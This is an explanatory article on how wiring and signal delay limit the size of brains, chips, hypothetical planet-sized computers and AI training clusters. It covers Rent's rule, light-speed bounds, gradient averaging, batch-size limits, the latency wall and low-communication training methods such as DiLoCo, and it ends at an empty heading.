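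Researchers have since mapped the fly's whole brain, which has about 130,000 neurons according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Repeatedly partitioning that network would be a stricter test, but nobody seems to have published one. According to the review *The fractal brain*, it is an open question whether the rule applies to the mammalian neocortex.

### How chip designers make room for wires

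Chip designers run wires through several layers of metal above the transistors. If p is 0.75 and the gates keep their spacing, a thousandfold increase in gates requires 5.6 times as much wire per gate, and so 5.6 times as many layers of the same kind. Designers can also make room for signal wires on the front of the chip by moving the power supply wires to the back, as in Intel's 18A manufacturing process, which entered production in 2025.

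Thinner wires also save space, but they conduct less well. Electrons in very thin copper scatter more often from rough edges and the boundaries between crystal grains (Wahby, 2019). Designers can make the longest wires thicker to compensate, much as large brains have a few thick axons. Ozaktas cites a calculation that the best width on a flat chip grows as the cube root of length, so a wire eight times as long should be twice as wide.

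Another option is to break Rent's rule deliberately. A microprocessor does much of its work internally, so it needs far fewer outside connections than the rule predicts for the amount of circuitry it contains. Several signals can also take turns on one wire. Ozaktas notes that using fewer connections often takes more time, because the same information has to move in more steps.

Ozaktas sees a similar break in the human brain. With 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and an exponent of 2/3, the rule predicts more than 10 billion outside connections, while the corpus callosum has only about 100 million fibers. But this comparison counts each connection as a separate wire, even though one axon serves many synapses. Counting one wire per neuron lowers the prediction to about 20 million, fewer than the callosum has, so whether the brain breaks the rule depends on what counts as a wire.

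Designers can also stack chips, replacing long horizontal wires with short vertical ones. Spreading a circuit over four layers halves its width and so roughly halves the length of its longest wires. Computer memory already uses this approach. The HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in 2025, allows stacks of up to 16 memory chips and doubles the data lines leaving each stack from 1,024 to 2,048.

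A stack with a fixed number of layers shortens wires by a fixed factor, but the wires still lengthen at the same rate as on a flat chip as each layer grows. For wire length to grow as slowly as in a solid cube, designers would have to add layers as they added gates. A cube of a billion gates would have 1,000 layers, and heat from the inner ones would be hard to remove.

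## Signal delay and distance in digital machines

Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. Optical fiber carries them at about 70% of the speed of light, or roughly 200 million meters per second, according to *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018). Axons conduct signals at roughly 1 to 100 meters per second, and most of the long axons between regions of the human brain conduct at 3 to 6 meters per second. A signal that takes 30 milliseconds to travel 15 centimeters along an axon would travel the same distance through optical fiber in less than a nanosecond.

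Engineers can't repeat this gain, because the speed of light is only about 1.4 times the speed of a signal in fiber. Processors have much more room to improve. Sandberg estimates that molecular devices could switch about 100,000 times faster than the computers of 2018 before their chemical bonds broke. As processors get faster, they can do more operations while a signal crosses the machine.

### Many connections on one wire

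An axon carries one neuron's pulses to a fixed set of targets. Two neurons couldn't easily share an axon, because nothing in a pulse identifies the neuron that sent it. Digital messages can include an address, so unrelated messages can take turns on the same wire.

*Locality, Communication and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* (Vitányi, 1988) describes an early example, the Connection Machine, which had 65,536 simple processors. Its designers put 16 processors on each of 4,096 chips and wired each chip directly to 12 others, using 24,576 wires. These were enough to connect more than two billion possible pairs of processors, because a message could pass from chip to chip and reach any processor in at most 12 hops.

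Sharing wires saves space but limits how many messages the machine can carry at once. If every processor in the Connection Machine sent a message to a random partner, the average message would take six hops, and each wire would have to carry about eight messages in each direction. Sharing therefore works best when most pairs of processors rarely communicate.

### Slow wires on chips

Signals travel much more slowly along the finest wires on a chip than along fiber. A longer wire has more electrical resistance, and it also takes more charge to change its voltage. A thicker wire has less resistance. For a wire of length L and thickness d, the delay is roughly:

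delay ∝ (L/d)²

Doubling a wire's length quadruples its signal delay. Shrinking its length and thickness together leaves the delay unchanged, so, as *Machines and Algorithms* (2017) points out, making a whole chip smaller does not speed up its wires.

Designers shorten the delay with repeaters, small circuits that renew the signal along a wire. If they divide the wire into ten segments, each segment has a hundredth of the original delay, so the total delay is a tenth of the original plus the time spent in the repeaters. With evenly spaced repeaters, delay grows in proportion to length instead of its square. Myelinated axons similarly renew the pulse at gaps in the myelin.

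Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that repeaters made up 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips. Even with these repeaters, a signal could not cross the chip in one clock cycle, the basic time step of a processor.

Moving data also takes energy. Markov estimates that wires and repeaters used 30 to 60% of a chip's energy, and says that communication was starting to use more energy than computation. *"Information-Friction" and its implications on minimum energy required for communication* (2014) treats this loss as a kind of friction and measures it in bit-meters, the number of bits multiplied by the distance they travel. In this model, sending a thousand bits 1 centimeter takes as much energy as sending a million bits a hundredth of a millimeter. Keeping most communication local therefore saves energy in chips, as it does in brains.

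### Delay counted in operations

A delay that is short in seconds can still be long for a fast processor. Sandberg suggested in 1999 that we compare systems by the number of steps their parts could complete while a signal crosses:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

A step could be the 1 to 2 milliseconds a signal takes to cross a synapse in a brain, or one clock cycle in a computer.

| System | Distance | Crossing time | Time per step | Steps per crossing |
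|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, fairly fast axons | 10 centimeters | 10–20 milliseconds | 1–2 milliseconds | About 10 |
| Single chip at 1 GHz | 1 centimeter | 0.3 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Computers at 2 GHz, linked by fiber | 500 meters | 2.5 microseconds | 0.5 nanoseconds | 5,000 |

A signal crosses the 500-meter machine several thousand times faster than one crosses the brain. But the machine's parts could complete 5,000 steps during its crossing, and the brain's parts only about ten during theirs, so the machine's delay is 500 times as long when measured in steps. A 2 GHz machine would have to be about 1 meter across to match the brain's ten steps.

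The figure for a chip comes from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which assumes that signals cross the chip at a tenth of the speed of light. At 4 GHz, a signal would take 1.3 steps to cross the same chip, which is closer to Markov's description.

The brain's figure depends on which axons we count. Sandberg's 1999 paper gives about one step, assuming signals travel at 100 meters per second, but a typical callosal axon, with a delay of 55 milliseconds, would give about 30 to 55 steps.

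A clock cycle also does much less work than a synaptic step. A neuron can combine thousands of inputs in one step, while a single processor needs many cycles to do the same. If a machine took 500 cycles to do the work of one synaptic step, a signal would again take ten steps to cross 500 meters of fiber. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing how delay changes as processors get faster than for ranking brains against computers.

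### Which measure matters for which task

When the outside world sets a deadline, only the delay in seconds matters. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives the example of an airbag, which must decide whether to inflate within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. In 15 milliseconds, a signal could cross the 500-meter machine 6,000 times, but it could cross a human brain only about once.

How much a machine gains from being large depends largely on whether the steps of a calculation must run in sequence. Some calculations, such as predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another, are long chains of steps in which each step needs the previous result. Spreading such a chain over a large machine only adds delay, so it should run on one fast processor.

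Other calculations are easy to divide but still need signals from every part of the machine. A billion processors can add a billion numbers in about 30 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. At 2 GHz and one cycle per round, the additions would take 15 nanoseconds. But bringing the results to the middle of a 500-meter machine takes at least 1.25 microseconds, about 80 times as long.

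*Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) models a flat computer whose processors and memory are spread evenly over its area, with signals traveling at the speed of light. In this model, making every part of the computer a billion times as powerful speeds up two common scientific calculations that need data from the whole machine by a factor of only about a thousand.

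A simple calculation shows where the thousand comes from. Suppose that a task has W operations, that the machine uses an area A to do them, and that each unit of area does p operations per second. The time is then roughly:

T ≈ W/(p × A) + √A/c

The first term is computing time, and the second is the time a signal takes to cross the area at speed c. A larger area reduces the first but increases the second, and the total is shortest when they are about equal. This minimum time is proportional to 1/p^(1/3), so increasing p a billionfold shortens it only a thousandfold.

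Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks, gained more in the model. It uses each number many times, and in the best layout each result needs data from only a small part of the machine.

In existing supercomputers, distance accounts for only a small part of the network delay. Karp and colleagues give a delay of about 1 microsecond, the time a signal takes to travel 200 meters in fiber. The supercomputer Frontier covers about 370 square meters, so it would be 19 meters wide if it were square. Most of its delay must come from the equipment that sends and routes messages, which engineers can still improve.

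A machine can also do other work while it waits. *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (Zinoviev, 2011) describes a hypothetical machine with 50,000 processors running at 20 GHz, several times faster than real ones. Its copper wiring would fill a sphere almost 10 meters across. Each memory request would pass through 16 network stages each way and take about 70,000 cycles, so every processor would need about 70,000 independent tasks to stay busy. Laser links could shrink the machine to about 3.3 meters, which by the same formula would cut the wait to about 7,000 cycles. Either wait would do little to slow work that divides into enough independent tasks, but most everyday programs would leave the processors idle.

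### Why delay grows with the number of parts

Faster signals shorten every delay, but they don't change how delay grows as a machine gets larger. Vitányi showed that it has to grow if every part takes up some room and signals have a finite speed. The most compact shape for N parts is a sphere. If each part has a volume of 1, the radius of the sphere is:

R = (3N/4π)^(1/3)

Every part is at least R away from some other part, so any calculation that depends on all of them takes at least R divided by the signal speed. This minimum delay grows as N^(1/3), so a machine with a thousand times as many parts has a minimum delay ten times as long.

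The bound holds even if wires take up no space and can pass through anything, so thinner wires or laser beams can't avoid it. Rearranging the network doesn't help either. A sphere of radius R/2 has an eighth of the volume of a sphere of radius R, so at most an eighth of the parts can be within R/2 of any given part. The other seven-eighths or more are farther away, so the average distance is at least 7R/16.

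Vitányi used this to find how long the links must be in a symmetric network, where every part and link has an equivalent position. If no two parts are more than D links apart, the average link is at least 7R/(16D) long. For a billion parts, this minimum average is about 270 part-widths if every part connects directly to every other, and about 9 if they connect in the Connection Machine's pattern, where D is 30. A grid can keep its links the same length as it grows, but messages then need more hops. Short paths through a network, like those in a small-world brain, reduce the number of hops but not the physical distance a signal must travel.

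Real wires take up space, which pushes the parts farther apart. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) cites a proof that any network of N nodes with a small number of links per node fits into a volume proportional to N^(3/2), with wires no longer than about N^(1/2). A brain with one long axon per neuron scales with the same exponents.

The cube root also applies to memory. *Memory access is O(N^(1/3))* (2025) models the time a processor takes to reach an item as growing with the cube root of memory size, so reaching an item takes twice as long when the memory is eight times as large. Programmers usually assume instead that a processor can reach any item equally quickly.

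Markov describes a related bound, derived by Fisher in 1988, on how much splitting a calculation among processors can speed it up. In t steps, signals in a three-dimensional machine can reach about t³ processors, each of which can do at most t operations, for a total of about t⁴ operations. A calculation that takes a trillion steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 1,000 steps on any three-dimensional machine, however many processors it has. On a flat machine, where the total is about t³ operations, it needs at least about 10,000 steps.

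These bounds allow enormous machines. For the trillion-step calculation, even the flat machine could be 100 million times as fast as a single processor. But adding processors can't keep longer calculations from taking more time. In three dimensions, the shortest possible time doubles when a calculation has 16 times as many steps.

### How heat makes the growth steeper

A machine packed as tightly as the cube-root bound allows would soon overheat. Every working part produces heat, which can leave only through the surface. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four.

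If each square meter of surface can release only a fixed amount of heat, an ordinary computer's total speed grows with the square of its radius instead of the cube, according to *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). Its radius, and therefore its signal delay, then grows as the square root of the number of parts working at full speed. With a thousand times as many parts, the delay is about 32 times as long, compared with ten times as long without the heat limit.

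Flat chips show the same square-root growth, partly for the same reason. *Generalizations of the Kolmogorov-Barzdin embedding estimates* (2011) quotes the computer scientists Brent and Kung, who gave heat, packing and testing as reasons to treat circuits as two-dimensional. In Zinoviev's model, too, both heat and wiring make the diameter grow as the square root of performance.

Pumping coolant through the machine helps remove heat, but the pipes take up space. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that in a large enough sphere, the volume left for computing also grows only as the square of the radius.

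Reversible computers would do better. Erasing information always releases heat, so by avoiding erasure they can in principle produce much less heat. *Engines of Parsimony* finds that their speed could grow as R^(5/2), so a thousandfold increase in speed would raise the delay about 16-fold. Nobody has built a large reversible computer.

Running the parts more slowly also reduces heat. In one example from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, slowing a reversible machine to 3% of its speed cuts its heat a thousandfold, so it could have 1,000 times the radius without getting hotter. It would then have a billion times the volume and do about 30 million times as much work per second. A signal would take 1,000 times as long to cross it, but the delay counted in steps would rise only about 32-fold because each step would take longer.

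### Very large minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how large biological and digital minds could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. The passage appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A brain whose axons conduct at 120 meters per second could fill about 0.11 cubic meters, or a sphere 60 centimeters across. An electronic system could fill about 6 × 10^17 cubic meters, the size of a dwarf planet. That is a sphere about 1,050 kilometers across, the distance a signal in fiber covers in 5 milliseconds.

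The limit for brains is generous, because few, if any, axons in the brain are that fast. At 27 meters per second, the highest speed cited earlier for monkeys, the largest brain would be about 1,300 cubic centimeters, slightly smaller than ours. At 5 meters per second, it would be 2.5 centimeters across. Human brains with typical axons fail Bostrom's test, so a mind can be single without passing it. For the digital mind, 10 milliseconds would be 20 million cycles at 2 GHz.

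Sandberg's 1999 paper allows more time for signals to travel, because the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. A digital mind that thought at human speed could then be about 30,000 kilometers across before light-speed delays slowed it down. The limit shrinks as the mind speeds up, so a mind that ran a million times faster could be only 30 meters across if it stayed equally unified.

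Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could stay unified by working on several timescales. Human brains already leave much of perception and movement to fast, low-level systems, which slower systems adjust when necessary. People often feel that they consciously chose an action that a lower-level system had started several hundred milliseconds earlier. A very large mind might add more levels, with the highest ones much slower than the rest. This is a conjecture. Such a design would suit tasks that divide into levels better than tasks that need constant exchanges across the whole machine.

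Sandberg designed "Zeus", an imaginary computer made mostly of diamond, with a radius of 9,000 kilometers and almost twice the mass of the Earth. Its parts would switch in about a trillionth of a second, so a signal between distant parts would take some 40 billion switching steps to arrive. A processor that had to respond within one step could be only 0.3 millimeters wide. Zeus would therefore work more like a vast number of tiny processors that rarely wait for one another than like one fast processor.

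Zeus would also have a wiring problem much like a brain's. Sandberg gave each processor about 100 links. Only 1% of them were long, but these would still take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. He placed the processors in a surface layer 1.35 kilometers thick, like a cortex, and filled the inside with links.

Even this layout probably allows too little space for wiring. Sandberg assumed optical links with a cross-section of 0.01 square micrometers each, but under the diffraction limit that Ozaktas describes, light with a wavelength of 1 micrometer needs about 100 times that area. The processors would then form a layer only about 14 meters thick. Sharing links would free much of the space, as it did in the Connection Machine, but signals between distant processors would then be delayed by waiting for link capacity as well as by travel time.

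## Communication limits in AI training clusters

Clusters that train AI models face the same two delays as Sandberg's imaginary computer, because data takes time to travel between chips and must wait when the links are full. The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many multiplications at once, and one training run can use more than 100,000 of them.

Training repeats the same cycle, often millions of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer and predicts each next token. A backward pass through the layers then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The training program uses the gradient to update all the parameters. Chips can share the work within a cycle, but each cycle starts from the updated model, so the cycles must run one after another.

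### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The copies average their gradients once per update, so they all make the same change. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, saves memory by storing only part of the model on each chip. Each chip then has to collect the missing parameters from the others shortly before using them.

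Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. Each chip passes its activations, the numbers its layers produce, to the chip with the next layers, and gradients return the same way. There is little to send, but the later chips have nothing to do until the first ones finish. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. In a simple schedule with N stages and m microbatches, the chips are idle for this fraction of the time:

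idle fraction = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

In a training pipeline with 8 stages, processors are idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 10% with 64. Newer schedules can fill this idle time with calculations that no other stage is waiting for.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips must add up their partial results before the next step can start. This happens several times per layer.

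Expert parallelism suits models that contain many specialist sub-networks, called experts. Each token uses only one or a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so a token's activations have to travel to the chips that hold the experts it uses.

| What the chips split | What they send | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The batch (data parallelism) | Gradients for all the parameters | Once per update |
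| The layers (pipeline) | Activations and their gradients | At each boundary between stages, for every microbatch |
| The matrices (tensor) | Partial results | Several times per layer, for every microbatch |
| The experts | Activations and their gradients | At each layer with experts, for every microbatch |

Large training runs combine these methods. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated which mix needs the least total traffic for a given model and batch. When a large cluster grows 16-fold, the best plan is to double the copies of the model, double the pipeline stages and use tensor parallelism to cut each matrix into four times as many pieces. Tensor parallelism can grow fastest because engineers can cut a matrix along both its height and its width, which means the traffic rises only as the square root of the number of pieces.

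The mix of parallelism methods also has to match the cluster's physical layout. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built for clusters spread over several data centers. Latency between racks in the same zone is 7 times the latency within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps tensor parallelism on the fastest links. It uses data parallelism over the longest distances because chips can average gradients while they do other work.

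### The cost of averaging gradients

One standard way to average gradients is to connect k chips in a ring and cut each gradient into k pieces. At every step, each chip sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it. After k − 1 steps, each chip has the complete sum for one piece, and another k − 1 steps pass the finished pieces around to everyone. If the gradient has size S, each link has bandwidth B and each step has latency a, the total time is:

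time ≈ 2(k − 1)/k × S/B + 2(k − 1) × a

The first term depends little on the number of chips, rising only from S/B for two chips to almost 2S/B for very many. The second term grows in proportion to k.

At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters has a gradient of 14 gigabytes. For training on Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that several of the studies below use, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the links between servers a bandwidth of about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip and a latency of 5 microseconds.

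| Chips in the ring | Transfer time | Latency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.55 seconds | 0.0006 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| 1,024 | 0.56 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| 16,384 | 0.56 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.56 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 1.56 seconds |

Whether this slows training depends on how much the chips can calculate in the meantime. If each chip processes two passages of 4,096 tokens per update and runs at 40% of its top speed, the backward pass takes about 0.57 seconds. The chips can start averaging the gradients of the last layers while still working on the earlier ones, so 1,024 chips could finish nearly all of the averaging during the backward pass. With 100,000 chips in one ring, about a second of averaging would remain after the backward pass, more than doubling the time per update.

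Engineers would not connect all 100,000 chips in a single ring. Meta's software can use methods in which the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of chips, so 100,000 chips need about 17 steps in each direction instead of 99,999. It still uses rings between distant groups of chips, because a chip in a ring exchanges data with only two others, which helps prevent congestion. Each group has about 4,000 chips, so a ring across a cluster of 100,000 has about 25 members.

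### Measured losses in large clusters

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 H100 chips, using fully sharded data parallelism. They gave each chip the same amount of work per training step, so the batch grew with the cluster. From 128 to 2,048 chips, the work each chip did per second fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips were only about 10 times as fast. Each chip used nearly as much power as before, so the energy needed per word rose by about half.

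Part of this loss came from how the work was split. In the largest experiments, also with 2,048 chips, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% because fewer chips then had to take part in each exchange of parameters.

The losses were greater when more chips shared a batch of the same size. Going from 16 to 256 chips lowered utilization, the share of the chips' top speed that training uses, from 40% to less than 15%. Training was therefore less than six times as fast with 16 times as many chips.

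Faster chips made communication a bigger problem, much as a fixed signal delay spans more steps of a faster processor. The H100 calculates more than three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but the links between chips inside a server are only 50% faster. On the same training task, utilization fell from 60% with A100s to 41% with H100s. The H100s still finished sooner, but by less than their higher speed would suggest.

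Later reports show that careful engineering can keep the losses moderate. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs with a scaling efficiency of about 80%. If that figure is relative to the smallest test, on 32 GPUs, then 128 times as many GPUs were about 100 times as fast. This required changes to the model code, the communication software and the network settings. Meta's new communication software shortened training steps for its Llama 4 models by up to 12% compared with Nvidia's standard library, so communication was still taking a noticeable amount of time.

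Hardware failures are a separate cause of diminishing returns. If one chip fails, the others usually have to stop, because the next update needs gradients from all of them. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated clusters under the harsh assumption that each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. Even if the system can drop the affected machines and continue, it spends only 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for 150,000 chips, so eight times as many chips do about 5.3 times as much work.

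### Why updates have to run in sequence

Engineers could keep every chip busy by giving each one more text, but this makes the batch larger, and larger batches eventually stop helping. The gradient from one batch is an estimate based on a sample, and adding examples makes it more accurate. Once the estimate points in nearly the right direction, however, updating the model and calculating a new gradient helps more than refining the current one.

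McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018. If b is the batch size and b_noise depends on how much the gradient varies between examples, the progress from one update is:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + b_noise/b)

A batch equal to b_noise makes half the maximum progress per update. Doubling the batch raises that to two thirds, which cuts the number of updates by only a quarter but requires twice as many chips to finish each update in the same time. Doubling a batch that is already 10 times b_noise saves less than 5% of the updates. The batch size at which returns start to fall quickly is called the critical batch size.

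The critical batch size grows during training because, as a model improves, it takes more examples to find its remaining errors. It should also be larger for bigger training runs, but nobody is sure by how much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows in proportion to the number of operations in the run raised to the power 1/6. They also cite a study by DeepSeek that found an exponent of 0.33. For a run with a million times as many operations, an exponent of 1/6 would allow a batch 10 times as large, while 0.33 would allow one almost 100 times as large.

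With either exponent, the amount of training text grows faster than the batch, so larger runs need more updates. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, with batches of 4 million tokens. A run of 10^26 operations then has about 4.6 million updates. If it has to finish in three months, each update can take at most 1.7 seconds. A run of 10^28 operations has ten times as many updates, so each can take at most 0.17 seconds.

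### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a three-month training run could get before moving data slowed it down. They treat the model as a stack of matrix multiplications and assume that chips never fail and that the work divides evenly among experts. In the simplest version of the calculation, they fix the batch at 4 million tokens and the model's depth at 100 blocks of two matrix multiplications each.

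Efficiency falls first because the pieces of work get too small. When chips multiply square pieces of a matrix, halving the width of each piece cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but only halves the results the chips must exchange. Small pieces also slow work inside a chip. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so at 8-bit precision it needs matrices at least 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy.

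In the full simulation, H100 utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can achieve when a training run reaches about 2 × 10^28 operations. By the simple formula, a run of that size would train a model with about 12 trillion parameters on 2.4 million chips. Beyond that size, adding chips still speeds up training, but each one contributes less.

The latency wall is a stricter limit. However small a matrix multiplication is, it takes at least about 9 microseconds, roughly half to run on the chip and half to exchange results. The calculation then goes as follows:

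- Each update needs two multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back, or 400 in sequence, which takes 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such updates.
- At 4 million tokens each, they cover 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters.
- Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the whole run has about 2 × 10^31 operations.

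A training run larger than the wall allows cannot finish on time, however many chips are added. The wall is therefore a maximum in the sense used for brains at the start, but only for a given deadline. A run that lasted twice as long could use four times as many operations, because it could train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Halving the latency or doubling the batch size would also allow four times as many operations.

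Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows where efficiency starts to fall in some of the other cases Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated for models without experts.

| Assumption | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary links between servers | 2 × 10^28 operations |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| Links between servers as fast as those inside them | 4 × 10^29 |
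| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Ordinary H100s, with DeepSeek's rule for batch size | 3 × 10^33 |

In the last row, the limit shifts by a factor of more than 100,000 without any change in hardware. Hofman's estimate of the best brain size also varied with its assumptions, but over a far narrower range. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek rule rather optimistic and say that batch size has received much too little research.

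Some later work bears on their assumptions. Simulations by Douillard and colleagues suggest that failures could lower efficiency well before clusters reach 2.4 million chips, unless training software stops requiring every chip to take part in every update. Fernandez and colleagues, however, note that newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB200, join more chips with the fastest links, which is a step toward the third row of the table.

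Cost may limit training runs before the wall does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 operations would cost more than a trillion dollars, and a run at the wall would cost about 20 times as much.

### How far current training runs are from the wall

In December 2026, alongside Kaplan's article on measuring capabilities, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many took "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

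Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall in training runs about 200 times larger than one of 10^26 operations, and they place the latency wall at runs about 200,000 times larger. A 10^26-operation run has 1.7 seconds for each update, nearly 500 times the 3.6-millisecond minimum. Latency hardly affects individual matrix multiplications at this scale, because each typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds.

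Training runs have not approached the efficiency limit as fast as the 2024 paper predicted. The paper put the limit at about 100 times the computation of the largest run at the time, and about three years away with training computation growing 4.2-fold a year. Two years of that growth would have produced runs of around 2 × 10^27 operations. Most Claude models were trained with less than a tenth of that, but the trend described the largest runs by any company, and other companies keep their figures secret.

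Models have kept improving anyway. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms rather than more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Models can therefore become more capable even if the number of operations in a training run is limited. If better methods let a developer get the same result from a tenth of the operations, a run just below the same limit produces a much more capable model.

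### Synchronizing less often

Chips can also communicate less by averaging less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced one such method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. Several groups of chips start with the same model and train on different text. Each group makes many updates on its own, often hundreds, and then the groups average the total change in each parameter. A second optimizer applies this average with momentum, which also moves the parameters partly in the direction of earlier changes. All the groups then continue training from the updated model.

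If the groups average once every 100 updates, they send about a hundredth as much data as they would by averaging after every update. But they still send it all at once, so the link needs high bandwidth even though it is idle most of the time, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by sending different fragments of the model at different times while training continues.

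The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so their average can be worse than a model trained with its copies kept synchronized. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports tests with a small language model, measured by perplexity (lower is better).

| Training method | Perplexity, 2 machines | Perplexity, 4 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging at every update | 34.1 | 34.1 |
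| DiLoCo, every 128 updates | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| DiLoCo, every 512 updates | 36.4 | 36.0 |

Averaging every 128 updates was slightly worse with two machines and slightly better with four, so it had no clear disadvantage. Averaging every 512 updates was 5 to 7% worse in both cases.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a version by Douillard and colleagues, also removes the waiting, so a group that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the others. Each group sends fragments to a central program whenever it is ready. After a short grace period, the program combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. With eight groups, the simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips spent 88% of its time on useful work instead of 58%, and the method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

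Decoupled DiLoCo produced models of about the same quality as ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with it on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. The results were more mixed after further training on useful skills. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of knowledge (18.6% compared with 21.4%) but higher in mathematics (35.4% compared with 23.8%). Differences this large in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy for such small models.

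The main doubt is whether this holds for the largest models. Douillard and colleagues compared the methods only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, though they found that DiLoCo did relatively better as models grew. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), however, reports that its version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training, and that later training stages did not close the gap.

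Other successors to DiLoCo reduce the remaining traffic. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between exchanges and needs 27% less communication than DiLoCo in pretraining. *NoLoCo* (2025) drops synchronization across all groups, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with partial mixing, which keeps the model copies close but not identical.

These methods make it easier to average gradients between copies of a model, but they don't remove the latency wall, which comes from the sequence of layers inside each copy and the number of updates. They would move the wall only if they also made larger batches useful.

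### Training across several sites

Less frequent communication makes it practical to train one model in several places. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A single H100 GPU in an ordinary cluster has a link of about 400 gigabits per second.

At 2 bytes per parameter, sending the whole model over such a link would take 38 to 96 seconds. If the model is split into 24 fragments, as in Douillard and colleagues' experiments, sending each fragment takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and the chips can keep training during the transfer.

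Distance is a smaller problem than bandwidth for this kind of training. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometers through fiber, which is negligible if the sites exchange fragments every few seconds. Splitting each layer between the same sites would be far too slow, because with 400 exchanges in sequence, every update would spend 8 seconds on signal travel alone.

Looser links also let developers use chips that are available only part of the time. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run that could use twice as many chips for half of its computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the normal time. Ordinary training took 2% longer than it did without the extra chips, because adding them and synchronizing with them took more time than they saved.

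### Sparse expert models

Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation more than communication. If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses one, the model can have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. But the cluster still has to send each token to its expert, so communication grows relative to computation.

Each expert also receives only a 64th of the batch, so its matrices are smaller and harder to process efficiently. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple formula, experts allow larger training runs only if the batch can grow faster than the square root of the number of experts, or more than eightfold for 64 experts. In their full simulation, experts mildly help H100s, raising the limit on efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to 7 × 10^28 operations, but slightly lower the limit for the older V100.

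The model assumes that each token goes to a single expert and that all experts get equal work. Real routers can send too many tokens to one expert, which leaves the chips that hold the other experts idle. Training programs discourage this with a penalty for uneven loads. In DiLoCo, each group can balance only its own load, so Douillard and colleagues were surprised that their expert models did about as well as ordinarily trained ones. The largest of their expert models used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

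### What clusters and brains have in common

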